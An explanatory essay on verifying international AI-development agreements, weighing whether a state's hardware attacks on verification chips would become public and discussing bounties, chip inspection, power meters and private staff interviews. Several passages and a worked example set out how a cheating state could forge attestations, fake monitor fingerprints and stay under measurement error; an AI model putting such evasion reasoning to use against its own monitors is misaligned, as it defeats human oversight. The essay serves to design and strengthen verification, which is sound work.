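We know about the cases here because somebody rediscovered, leaked, captured or declassified them. Attacks that are still secret are missing, including the best-kept ones. After GCHQ's announcement, Schneier noted that outsiders didn't know whether the NSA had also invented public-key cryptography, and if so when.

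A simple calculation shows how much this can distort estimates of how long attacks stay secret. Suppose a state discovers 100 attacks in one year, and each year after that outsiders find 5.7 per cent of those still secret. After ten years, 44 are public, and they stayed secret for about four and a half years on average. A historian who looked only at those 44 might conclude that such secrets last four or five years. If the other 56 are found at the same rate, the average for all 100 will be about 17 years.

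The RAND study largely avoids this problem because the owners of the flaws handed over those that nobody else had found as well as those that others had. As far as the public knows, no intelligence service has done the same for its attacks on hardware.

### What AI systems changed in 2026

The data in both rediscovery studies end by 2017, when people and fairly simple automatic tools searched for flaws. AI systems that can read and test code now search for them too. In July 2025 Google said that its Big Sleep system had found a flaw that only attackers had known about in SQLite, a database program built into most phones. A verifier would hope for this kind of rediscovery, but Google's analysts had already seen signs that somebody was preparing an attack, which gave the system some guidance on where to look.

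Anthropic made a much larger claim in April 2026, when it announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Developers had not yet fixed most of the flaws, so outsiders had to take the total largely on trust, but the OpenBSD flaw was public and fixed.

A state might have counted on keeping secret a flaw that survived 27 years of expert review. If AI systems raise the yearly rate of discovery, secret collections will lose their value faster. At a rate of 5.7 per cent a year, outsiders need about 12 years to find half of a collection, but at a hypothetical 30 per cent they would need about two. The state can use similar systems to find replacements, however, so its collection may turn over faster without shrinking.

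These results concern software, where a model can run a program thousands of times and see at once whether an attack works. They are not evidence that AI systems can find physical attacks on chips. Somebody still has to build the interposer and fit it to the machine, and a failed attempt may waste days of work or ruin a processor. Firmware lies in between. Fabricked and the attack by Shen and Qin both exploited mistakes in how AMD's chips start up and load their firmware, and an AI system with a copy of the code could search for similar mistakes. Outsiders could search the code of a device designed for a treaty only if its owners gave it to them.

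## Would a rival state's best hardware attack on AI verification be published?

A rival state's best attack would probably not be published if it works on a device built only for the treaty. The state that found it would want to keep it secret, few outsiders could study the device, and the cheating would take place inside the state's own buildings. An attack on a commercial chip is more likely to become public, because academics who buy the same chip may find it too. Even if the attack stays secret, other evidence could still expose the AI project it was meant to hide.

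### The rules for people who find flaws

In July 2021 the Chinese government issued rules on handling security flaws in network products. Duan and Xie (2021), in *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products*, explain that the rules cover hardware as well as software. A company must report flaws in its own products to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish a flaw before the maker has acted on it unless they assess it with the maker and report it to two ministries, which then control publication. They also may not release programs for exploiting a flaw or give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the maker.

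The rules took effect that September, and Digital Policy Alert's *Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities* lists them as still in force. Lawyers and analysts disagree about who must meet the two-day deadline. Duan and Xie say it applies to makers, and that the rules only encourage independent finders to tell the government. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, wrote in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that companies and researchers must submit every flaw they discover. A legal guide, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, places the duty on network operators.

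In practice the difference may be small. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) points out that a researcher who wants to publish has to go through the maker, which then has two days to tell the ministry. Regulators have also punished a company for not reporting a flaw in somebody else's product. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because it had not told them about a serious flaw in Log4j, a free software component used by companies worldwide.

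The industry ministry shares the reports with the police ministry and with China's national computer emergency team. Cary and Del Rosso found that the emergency team's partners include a company that has worked for the Chinese military and an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. State Security also has its own database, to which 151 companies report at least 1,955 software flaws a year, at least 141 of them critical. Cary told The Record that an American version would require everyone to report flaws to the civilian cyber-defence agency, with the CIA and the NSA as the agency's partners.

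Cary and Del Rosso think State Security almost certainly evaluates the flaws it receives for use in attacks. Their own evidence is mostly regulations and membership lists, which show who can see a report but not what happens to it afterwards. They also cite work from 2017 that found signs that a State Security database had delayed publishing critical flaws so that hackers could use them.

The United States has no general duty of this kind. American researchers mostly decide for themselves whom to tell about a flaw. When a government agency finds one, officials from several agencies decide whether to inform the maker or keep it for spying, under a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. According to Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline*, the process generally favours disclosure. The usual argument for disclosure is that Americans use the product too and need protection.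 Officials do not normally publish their decisions on individual flaws, so outsiders can't check how often officials accept that argument.

That argument would apply differently to a device that both parties to a treaty had installed. If American engineers found a flaw in it and kept quiet, China could find the same flaw and use it to cheat. A government that meant to comply would therefore want the flaw repaired, but one that meant to cheat would keep it secret. Neither country's rules would make the government publish an attack that its own laboratory had developed for cheating.

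The Chinese rules could also silence people who had nothing to do with the cheating. Suppose a doctoral student in Shanghai finds a way to forge attestations from a Chinese-made AI chip. The student would be allowed to tell the chip's maker, which must tell the ministry, but would not be allowed to tell an American verifier. If Nvidia made the chip, the student could legally tell Nvidia, and the verifier might hear about it from the company.

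### What Chinese researchers do publish

Despite these rules, Chinese academics have continued to publish attacks on secure enclaves. Shen and Qin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences did so in 2026. In 2022 a researcher at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen and colleagues in Ohio and Germany published a study of how AMD's encrypted memory leaks secrets through repeated ciphertexts. TEE.fail later exploited the same kind of repetition.

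Both disclosures are compatible with the 2021 rules, which allow researchers to tell a foreign maker about flaws in its own product. The disclosures may also have given the Chinese government early notice. Cary and Del Rosso say that the reporting duty applies to companies doing business in China. If AMD complied, the ministry would have heard about Shen and Qin's first discovery in January 2026, about four months before AMD's customers did. Neither AMD nor the ministry has said whether AMD reported it.

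Other Chinese discoveries have become harder for foreigners to obtain. For about a decade Chinese teams dominated the leading international hacking contests, where researchers demonstrate new flaws for prize money and the products' makers then fix them. That ended in 2018, when China stopped its researchers from taking part abroad, according to the Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022). The head of Qihoo 360, a large Chinese security company, had called software flaws "important strategic resources" that "should stay in China". Duo's *How Security Flaws Became a National Resource in China* reports that after the 2021 rules, at least one foreign company saw a "significant decrease" in the flaws reported to it from China.

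One company's experience is weak evidence, and the published enclave papers show that the state hasn't stopped all such work. But those papers reveal little about what the state would do with its best attack. Officials probably had little reason to suppress Shen and Qin's work on an outdated processor. They would have much more reason if an academic happened to discover the method that was hiding a secret AI project, and if they did suppress it, outsiders would see only that no paper had appeared.

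### Finding the same attack independently

A rival state's academics might publish the attack. At the lower rate from the RAND software study, outsiders would have a 25 per cent chance of finding the attack within five years if the chip is on open sale, and probably a much lower chance if they can't buy it.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts, including several hardware security researchers, for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper that had not yet been formally peer reviewed. One expert said that researchers had broken every hardware security module, a component dedicated to guarding secrets, that they had been able to obtain. In another anecdote, a laboratory did 90 per cent of its attack testing on open-source hardware because it was much easier to study. A closed treaty device might therefore have no publicly known flaws simply because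 nobody outside government had tried to break it.

Many of the security experts also said that the treaty scenario differed from the threats they normally consider. A cloud customer who distrusts the owner of a data centre can usually still trust the company that designed the chips. Under a treaty, the designer, the factory, the owner and the users may all be working for the same government.

A state with its own chip industry has an option that no academic team has. It could put a hidden weakness only into the chips that go to its secret project. Foreign researchers who bought the ordinary version could study it for years without finding the weakness, because those chips would not contain it. The drawback is that more people would know. An interviewee with manufacturing experience told Baker and colleagues that changing an existing chip's design normally requires several layers of approval,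 and that many people in the company would hear of it.

A state may also have more than one attack. Suppose it has three, and outsiders have a 25 per cent chance of finding each within five years. The chance that they find all three is 0.25³, or less than 2 per cent, so the state would probably still have an unpublished one to use. This assumes that the attacks have nothing in common, but several published enclave attacks depend on the same weak memory encryption, and a new chip that corrected it would stop them all.

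### Cheating without a victim

Unlike the makers of Flame and Operation Triangulation, a prover attacks only its own machines, so no victim can capture the attack. Inspectors could still catch a physical attack in progress, for instance by finding an interposer under a memory module.

The inspectors' chances of detecting an attack depend on how much warning the prover gets. The DDRop device takes only minutes to install and presumably not much longer to remove, and Battering RAM reports that its attack leaves no trace. If an inspection were announced the day before, the inspectors would probably find ordinary servers.

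The prover can also practise its attacks before using them. It owns plenty of the same chips, and it may have copies of the verifier's monitoring equipment, since each side would want to examine the other's devices before allowing them into its data centres. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft describing a verification system for rival states, warns that a cheat can test attacks in secret on replicas and use only those that prove reliable.

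Practice matters a great deal when a project needs thousands of chips. Suppose the prover has to tamper with 5,000 machines, and each attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a fault that the verifier would notice. The chance of at least one such fault is

1 − (1 − 0.001)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

If a year of rehearsals reduces the risk to one in a million per machine, the chance of a noticeable fault falls to about 0.5 per cent. These numbers are invented, but a state would be willing to spend heavily on a replica to rehearse on if it reduced the risk this much. An attack that steals one key and uses it to sign for many machines would need even fewer risky steps.

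A replica can include only what the prover knows about. If the verifier keeps some tests secret, or chooses at random which records to examine, the prover can't rehearse for the exact inspection it will face.

### How many people would know?

Attacking a chip takes very few people. A hardware security academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States had 100 to 200 researchers in the field, including graduate students, and perhaps only a handful of groups that were very good at attacks. Another academic estimated that Europe had 200 or more serious researchers. East Asia also has significant groups. The US and European figures are each one person's estimate, but nobody seems to have published a better count.

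AI projects are much larger. Baker and colleagues counted the people credited in the papers on three leading models.

| Model | Core contributors | All contributors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 |

The companies define "contributor" differently, and their lists probably omit people who built and maintained the data centres. The lists still show that a secret project to train a leading model might involve hundreds of people, while ten might be enough to develop the attack that hides it.

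As a rough calculation, suppose each person who knows a secret has a 0.2 per cent chance of revealing it in any year, independently of the others. The chance that *n* people keep it for five years is then 0.998⁵ⁿ. Over five years, ten people would have about a 10 per cent chance of leaking the attack, while 287 people would have about a 94 per cent chance of leaking the project.

The second figure is almost certainly too high for a determined police state. The far larger Soviet biological weapons programme went more than 14 years without a senior defector. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a small, well-vetted and closely watched group would weaken any method that depends on leaks. They add that AI projects may need fewer people as AI systems do more of the engineering.

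The attack may also need more than ten people once the state starts using it. Technicians have to fit the devices in the data centre, and officials have to approve the plan. The technicians might not understand what they were installing, but they could describe it.

So few researchers attack processors that a verifier might notice if the leading ones stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. A careful state, however, would avoid a noticeable gap in publications by recruiting people who had never published anything.

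*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, counts about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice a large hidden project with many researchers and chips, but not necessarily a small one. By that reasoning, a team working only on the attack would be among the hardest projects to find.

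Leaks from China's hacking industry do happen. In 2024 somebody posted files on GitHub that apparently came from i-Soon, a Chinese security company that worked for the government. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that in one chat, employees mentioned asking the police ministry for unpublished flaws from the Tianfu Cup, a Chinese hacking contest. Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, who studied the logs for the Atlantic Council, concluded that the contest probably supplied the ministry with flaws. But learning that a ministry knows of a flaw is not enough to repair it. A leak about a treaty device would need to include technical details, or at least identify the part to examine.

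### Combining the three routes

If the state itself never publishes, outsiders can learn about an attack by rediscovering it, capturing it in use or hearing of it from an insider. Let *r*, *c* and *l* be the chances of these over five years. If the three are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *l*)

The following table is an illustration, not a forecast. The 25 per cent for rediscovery comes from the lower rate in the RAND software study, and the other inputs are guesses. The last column assumes the same risk every year.

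| Attack | Rediscovery | Capture | Leak | Outsiders learn within five years | Within the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a commercial chip in other people's machines | 25% | 30% | 10% | 53% | 14% |
| On a commercial chip in the state's own data centre | 25% | 2% | 10% | 34% | 8% |
| On a purpose-built treaty device in the state's own data centre | 5% | 2% | 10% | 16% | 3.5% |

An attack used for ordinary spying has a slightly better than even chance of becoming public within five years. The chance falls to about a third if the state uses the attack only at home, and to about a sixth for a device that outsiders can't obtain. The first-year figures may be more relevant to AI, because a state could train a forbidden model in months and wouldn't need the attack to stay secret for five years.

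The result depends heavily on how often outsiders rediscover secret flaws. The RAND study's survival estimate implies that they find about 52 per cent within five years, which would raise the middle row from 34 to 58 per cent. At that rate, a verifier that relied on well-studied commercial chips could expect to hear about most attacks eventually. No comparable data exist for the bottom row, where even 5 per cent may be too high if the device's design is secret.

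The routes are probably not completely independent. A government's discipline probably affects its ability to prevent both leaks and captures, so those routes would tend to succeed or fail together. That makes the chance that at least one works lower than the formula gives. But inspectors could learn what to look for from a published paper, and an insider might speak up after reading that other people already knew.

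### Learning of an attack without publishing it

The percentages in the table are the chances that somebody outside the state learns of the attack, not that the public does. Academics normally publish, but inspectors and defectors report to bodies that may keep the discovery secret. If half of the captures and leaks stayed secret, the chance of publication in the bottom row would be about 11 per cent rather than 16.

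Private knowledge may be enough to catch this one state. The verifier can demand an inspection, look for the right traces and stop trusting the affected attestations. It may even do better by keeping quiet, since the prover will keep using a method it believes is safe.

A verifier might also hesitate to publish an attack because it can't repair the flaw. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly the number of data-centre chips the company shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each. Publishing the attack before replacements were ready would show every other prover how to cheat.

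But the other members of the agreement would go on relying on a broken device. And if the verifier is a state with its own AI data centres, as it would be in an agreement between the United States and China, it could copy the attack instead of reporting it, and its rival would then be relying on a device that the verifier could defeat.

### Why a secret attack may not be enough

The case for optimism starts from the fact that a cheat in a treaty has to remain hidden. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* borrows this idea from the cryptographers Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, who called such an opponent a covert adversary. An ordinary hacker can fail a hundred times and try again. A state that wants its rival to keep complying loses its advantage the first time it is caught. It should therefore cheat only if its expected gain, *G*, is greater than the chance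 of detection, *p*, times the cost of getting caught, *C*. The verifier deters it if

*p* × *C* > *G*

If a state would lose four times as much by getting caught as it could gain by cheating, any chance of detection (*p*) above 25 per cent should deter it. On the illustrative figures, the risk that outsiders discover the attack would be enough by itself to deter cheating with a commercial chip in the state's own data centre (34 per cent), but not with a purpose-built device (16 per cent). However, *p* includes every way of catching the state, and most of them don't require anyone to understand the attack.

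Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses the security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices, which would copy some of the traffic between chips or measure physical quantities such as electrical power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. A forged attestation defeats only the layer inside the chips.

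Power meters could give the verifier evidence of a hidden training run even if it did not know how the prover had forged the attestations. For example, a data centre with 10,000 AI chips has 24 million chip-hours available in 100 days. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared work should have taken if the prover ran it efficiently. If the estimate is 20 million but the meters show that all the chips were busy throughout, the prover has to explain the other 4 million.

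This works only for large discrepancies. The efficiency of AI chips varies with the task and the software, which makes the verifier's estimate uncertain. If the estimate could be wrong by 10 per cent, a prover could hide about 2 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors suit agreements that can tolerate some undeclared computing. They also warn that a fixed margin of error becomes more dangerous over time, as developers learn to train capable models with less computing power.

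The prover would also have to fake the monitoring data, because the verifier would notice at once if it stopped arriving. Under the system in the working draft, monitors copy network traffic and continually send the verifier short fingerprints of it. The verifier later picks some fingerprints at random, and the prover must produce data that match. A successful attack therefore has to make the monitors produce false fingerprints and then supply believable records that match them, perhaps months later, while also deceiving the other layers.

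If five other layers each had a 20 per cent chance of catching a violation, and they were independent, at least one would catch it about 67 per cent of the time. But one government controls the buildings, employs the staff and may have designed the chips, so whatever weakens one layer may weaken several. If all five nearly always failed together, the chance would stay near 20 per cent. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress, and they say it is unclear how effective the human layers are.

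A state that is nearly caught can also blame its equipment. According to the working draft, a fingerprint may fail to match because of cheating, a software bug or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit in memory. A verifier that treats every mismatch as a violation will soon wreck the agreement, but if it excuses them all, a covert adversary can fail without being accused. This weakens the claim that a cheating state must succeed every time. The state only has to avoid failures that nobody could mistake for an accident, and only until the forbidden training ends.

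The violation is probably easier to discover than the attack that hides it, because hundreds of people, thousands of chips and a large supply of electricity leave more evidence than ten engineers with a replica. If an intelligence service found the hidden project, the verifier could deduce that somebody had forged the attestations from that data centre. But it might never learn how, and it would then have to decide whether to keep trusting the same device everywhere else.

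## How can an AI agreement find failures that nobody publishes?

A rival's engineers won't report the flaws they plan to use, so an agreement would have to pay other people to find those flaws before any state relies on the device. To catch violations, it could let the prover's staff talk to the verifier regularly and in private, and set up a body that can act on secret intelligence. Most of these measures are still only proposals. Those that depend on people could start soonest, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government that frightens its own citizens.

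### Paying people to break the device

Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that chip manufacturers rarely hire leading research laboratories to test the security of their products. Nvidia said that it had no bug bounty programme, and companies that do have one rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical hardware flaw.

The builders of a verification device could send free samples and design files to laboratories in several countries, pay the staff for their time, and offer a large bounty. Paying for time matters because a bounty rewards only successful attacks, and a verifier also needs to know which attacks failed. Even a $10 million bounty would be less than 0.01 per cent of the $120 billion that replacing flawed AI chips might cost.

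Baker and colleagues recommend building and piloting the technology, then having world-class attackers test it before mass production. The attackers might compete in an international contest run by NIST, the American standards institute, or come from intelligence agencies. Those agencies probably employ some of the best people for the job, but, as with the laboratories that test seals for the IAEA, using several agencies from rival states would be safer.

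Two independent teams can also provide a rough estimate of how many flaws remain. If the first team finds *a* flaws, the second finds *b*, and *m* of them are the same, the estimated total is

*N* = (*a* × *b*) / *m*

If two teams find 12 and 10 flaws, and 6 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 (12 × 10 ÷ 6). The teams have found 16 distinct flaws, so about four remain. Software engineers borrowed this method from biologists, who use it to count fish. It assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the estimate too low, and a state's best attack is likely to use a flaw that is hard to find.

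### Does the chip match its design?

Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same monitoring devices, with open designs that they have examined and perhaps developed together. The designs should be as simple as possible. Linux has millions of lines of code, and researchers found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. Some hypervisors, the programs that keep virtual machines apart, have only tens of thousands of lines. One security expert thought such a program would be suitable even for high-stakes uses after extensive auditing.

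A factory could build a chip that differs from the approved design. To detect this, engineers can strip a chip layer by layer, photograph each layer with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the agreed layout. A modern chip may have up to 100 layers, and the process destroys it, so a verifier could examine only a sample. The verifier should choose that sample from chips already in service, because otherwise the prover could supply clean ones.

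If the prover has altered one chip in a hundred, inspectors who take apart 100 chips at random have about a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one altered chip. Somebody must also check the agreed design for hidden weaknesses, because a chip that matches the design will have the same weaknesses.

Shih and colleagues, whose November 2026 paper for the Safe AI Forum has both Chinese and Western authors, discuss what mutually trusted research and development on verification would require. Joint development would let engineers from both countries notice flaws early, but it would also show both governments the weak points equally early.

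### A guard that can destroy the chip

The best-known design for a separate device is the flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes it as a secure processor that works alongside an AI chip. It could save snapshots of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, or control which other chips it communicates with. A protective enclosure might destroy the chip if it detected tampering.

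Such a device could find a mismatch that a forged attestation would hide, because it doesn't rely on the AI chip's own keys. It also guards against physical attacks, since a prover would have to get through the enclosure before fitting an interposer. But if the device can destroy chips, a hidden command from a rival could disable a whole data centre, and a false alarm could ruin expensive equipment. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any action that would disable chips.

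In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues are more cautious about the strongest versions, which would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chip.

Funding has been small: the Survival and Flourishing Fund granted $4.1 million for flexHEG research in 2024, enough to buy about 137 AI chips at $30,000 each. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy announced a further $2 million to $10 million for hardware-enabled mechanisms, including some not meant for verification. Baker and colleagues found that most of the specific problems they listed were still getting little or no work in early 2025. There is no well-known public trial in which attackers with anything like a state's resources tried to defeat a flexHEG, so the grants are little evidence of whether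 one would survive such an attack.

### Would open testing help the cheat?

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a design and inviting attacks on it could also show the prover's engineers how to fool it, especially if nobody has time to make it airtight. They suggest publishing some details and keeping others confidential, so that a cheating prover also has to worry about checks it doesn't know of.

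In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch cryptographer, argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the machine, so that only the key has to stay secret. His argument applies even more strongly to a treaty device, because the prover will already have examined it. Hiding the design would mostly prevent academics from examining it. The verifier should instead keep secret which records it will select and when inspectors will arrive.

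The danger of publishing an attack also depends on timing. Before production begins, an published attack is of little use to a cheater, because the flawed device will not be installed. After installation, the same paper could show a cheater how to defeat devices already in use. Contracts with testers could therefore require them to delay publication and to tell both governments about a flaw at the same time, so that neither can exploit it before the other knows.

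Existing laws might prevent this. The agreement would need to exempt treaty equipment from China's 2021 rules on reporting flaws, and American secrecy law might need a similar exemption.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, would restrict research that undermines verification. Its examples concern new ways to train models and make chips, but a nervous government could read the restriction as covering research into attacks on verification devices. An explicit right to test the devices would remove the doubt.

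The draft also requires operators to switch the chips off if verification methods prove inadequate, and inspectors would check that they stayed off. That would protect the other parties while engineers repaired a flaw. But a government that found and reported a flaw in a shared device might have to close its own data centres along with its rival's, which gives even an honest government a reason to keep quiet. A fund to compensate the owners, or extra inspectors who could do the broken device's job for a few months, would weaken that reason.

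### Six ways to notice a violation

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two main tasks. The verifier must check that the prover did its declared AI work as described and that the resulting models meet the rules. It must also check that known data centres aren't doing undeclared work and that no hidden ones exist. Each of the six layers could, at least in principle, cover both tasks.

| Layer | What might reveal a violation | Main weakness |
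|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A signed record that contradicts the declared work | The prover may forge the record, and nobody can repair the circuits |
| Network taps | Traffic between chips that doesn't fit the declared work | Taps can store only samples, and encryption may hide the content |
| Power meters and other sensors, with reruns of some declared work | More computing than the declared work needs | Estimates are imprecise |
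| Whistleblower programmes | An employee who knows that a declaration is false | A small, loyal team may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Answers that contradict one another | People can rehearse a story |
| National intelligence | An intercepted message, a human source, a suspicious purchase | Other countries may be unable to check the claim |

Building the devices would be a large engineering project. A network tap copying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it would have to sample the data or analyse them immediately. The links between AI chips carry far more data, and Nvidia's are proprietary. Precise measurement might also require a sensor for every chip, and analysts estimated that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise.

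Weaker checks can still help, because evading them can expose a cheating state to stronger ones. For example, a state might hide a data centre from satellites by building it under water. But few companies know how to do that, and their employees could also report it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that many agreements appear verifiable without speculative technology, though some would need major investment. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing AI development. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which amodo wrote after that appeal, recommends combining technical methods with intelligence, whistleblowers and audits.

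### Half an hour in a private room

A telephone hotline would be of little use to an engineer whose government films his office and controls his computer. Baker and colleagues therefore propose regular meetings in person, which the prover would accept as part of the agreement. The procedure would work roughly as follows:

1. The two sides agree on what counts as a violation, which questions the verifier may ask, and what staff may disclose.
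2. The prover names the employees who do relevant work. The verifier compares the list with publications and social media, and checks that each person knows what someone in that job should know.
3. These employees regularly visit a building near their workplace that the verifier has secured. Everyone stays for the same length of time, so a long visit doesn't identify a whistleblower.
4. Each employee reads the prover's declarations about their own work on a computer. Representatives of both sides supervise the room but can't see the screen or keyboard. The verifier takes only a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, which shows whether they match the declarations it received elsewhere.
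5. The employee says whether the declarations are accurate and answers the agreed questions, without handing over code, data or models.
6. If the employee reports a violation, the verifier looks for independent evidence. It pays a reward only if it finds some, and the employee may also receive asylum.

Step 4 is the main advantage over a hotline, because an employee doesn't have to know that anything is wrong. The Soviet Union kept many biologists quiet by telling them their work was defensive. An AI engineer in a similar position might believe a training run was legal, then notice that the declaration lists its chips as running a customer chatbot.

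Honest employees can also help a verifier. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes whistleblower protections as a way for staff to credibly vouch for their employers' claims. If hundreds of people privately give a verifier the same ordinary account, the verifier has some reason to believe it.

The meetings would be practical for an AI developer. If 500 people each had a half-hour meeting every three months, a round would take 250 hours, or about eight weeks for one interviewer holding 30 hours of meetings a week. A round at a company with about 100,000 employees, such as the chipmaker TSMC, would take 50,000 hours. Baker and colleagues would mostly invite people in the most relevant jobs, which risks missing a cleaner or an electrician who had seen something.

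During the same visits, an interviewer might ask two technicians separately which machines they repaired in March and why, then compare their answers. Baker and colleagues note that a reliable lie detector would help, but advise against developing one because governments could abuse it.

#### A meeting for people who break chips

A similar programme could be set up for hardware attackers. The field is so small that Baker and colleagues think a verifier could perhaps identify most of its leading researchers and give them a chance to report.

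The agreement's verification body might meet with specialists who have published research and ask whether anyone had sought their help with a treaty device, or whether a colleague had suddenly moved to secret work. These meetings could expose an attack that AI engineers on the forbidden project may know nothing about. They would miss specialists who had never published, and a government would be unlikely to name those in its own laboratories.

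### Would anyone speak?

Whether these programmes would work is unclear. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews are likely to be effective, and point to strong precedents. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because the result depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. A state would struggle to select the hundreds of engineers behind a leading model for loyalty alone, but it could more easily select the few people who forged the attestations that way.

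Intimidation is probably the more serious problem. In November 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, and to take them and their families abroad to do so. Hans Blix, who led the inspectors responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, told the Council the following March that his team had requested private interviews with 38 people and only 10 had accepted on its terms. Iraq turned out to have no active programme of the kind the inspectors were looking for, so the refusals weren't evidence of one. People may refuse a private interview simply because their government might suspect them afterwards.

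Compulsory visits for everyone would remove some of that suspicion. But Baker and colleagues would also let the prover ask its staff whether the verifier had pressed them for secrets. That protects companies from spying, but it also gives security officers an excuse to question each employee about the meeting. The verifier's building would also need legal protection similar to an embassy's, because otherwise the police could wait at the door.

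The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft offers more protection but less privacy. It covers whistleblowers' relatives and close associates, provides for asylum and safe travel, and makes retaliation a violation in itself. But it also lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews about restricted research, to prevent misconduct, and few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials.

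Rewards might persuade some people to report failures and tempt others to invent them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023, giving each 10 to 30 per cent of the fines their information helped to secure. Paying only after independent confirmation, as Baker and colleagues suggest, removes most of the financial incentive to lie. It doesn't stop someone from lying to obtain asylum, as the Iraqi defector Curveball did, so the verifier should also wait for confirmation before acting on a report. The draft leaves out financial rewards because a government might see them as paying its citizens to betray their country.

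AI systems may also replace many of the staff who could report violations. Baker and colleagues expect that some people would still lead the organisations, maintain the buildings and supervise the AI. They also raise the possibility of requiring developers to train AI systems that work as engineers to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A prover could remove that training, but would need a person to do it, and that person could become a whistleblower. Scher and Thiergart think that developers could probably make current systems follow such principles after a few years of research, but that doing so with more capable ones may be extremely difficult.

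### Who should receive the secrets?

The draft treaty would create a technical body with a division to receive intelligence from governments and reports from whistleblowers, through confidential and optionally anonymous channels. An Executive Council, initially consisting of the United States and China, would decide whether to act on this information by sending inspectors.

Members would promise not to interfere with one another's national technical means or deliberately hide things from them. The wording comes from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which helped protect the satellites that found the Krasnoyarsk radar. This promise would help less with AI, because a satellite can't see what chips inside an ordinary data centre are computing. Baker and colleagues also note that better security for AI models, meant to stop theft, could make cyber-espionage less useful for verification.

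If a member presented credible information about a site, the council could order a challenge inspection. The host would have to grant access within 24 hours. Until then, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country would face at most 20 such inspections a year.

The council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so with only two members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft bases this procedure, instead lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote to stop it. Even so, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so an easier procedure doesn't guarantee that governments will use it.

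Another clause requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China. This is meant to reassure both that the body isn't hiding evidence. But if an American agency reported a secret Chinese project, China would receive the report too, which would worsen the disclosure dilemma that the body should relieve. The clause also appears to conflict with the promise to protect whistleblowers' identities. An agreement could avoid both problems by giving the accused state only the location and the question that inspectors want answered, not the raw report.

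### A forged data centre

Suppose a state declares a data centre with 20,000 AI chips in 2,500 servers and says they all run an approved chatbot. Its engineers have learned to forge attestations. For 90 days they use 5,000 of the chips, in 625 servers, to train a forbidden model. These numbers, and those that follow, are invented.

The attestations look perfect, but a verifier that keeps a register of every server's certificate might still notice one stolen identity appearing on hundreds of machines. To avoid this, the engineers would have to tamper with all 625 servers. At $159 in parts per device, the price given for the DDRop attack, that would cost about $100,000. The money would be no obstacle, but the technicians who fitted the devices would then know something about the tampering.

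**Network taps** between the servers might record large, regular exchanges that running a chatbot wouldn't produce. The draft treaty notes that, with 2025 methods, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one. To hide training, the engineers would have to defeat the taps too, or encrypt the traffic and explain why.

The power meters would show more computing than the chatbot needs. The forbidden training uses 10.8 million chip-hours, which is 25 per cent of the 43.2 million the data centre has available in 90 days. A verifier whose estimates are accurate to within 10 per cent should notice. The state could stay below that margin by using only 1,500 chips, but the training would then take 300 days.

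The staff would therefore have more time to come forward. Suppose 60 people know enough to contradict the declaration, and each attends a private meeting every three months. The chance that at least one discloses what they know depends on how likely each person is to do so at any one meeting.

| Chance that a person speaks at a meeting | 90 days, one meeting each | 300 days, three meetings each |
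|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 84% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 16% |

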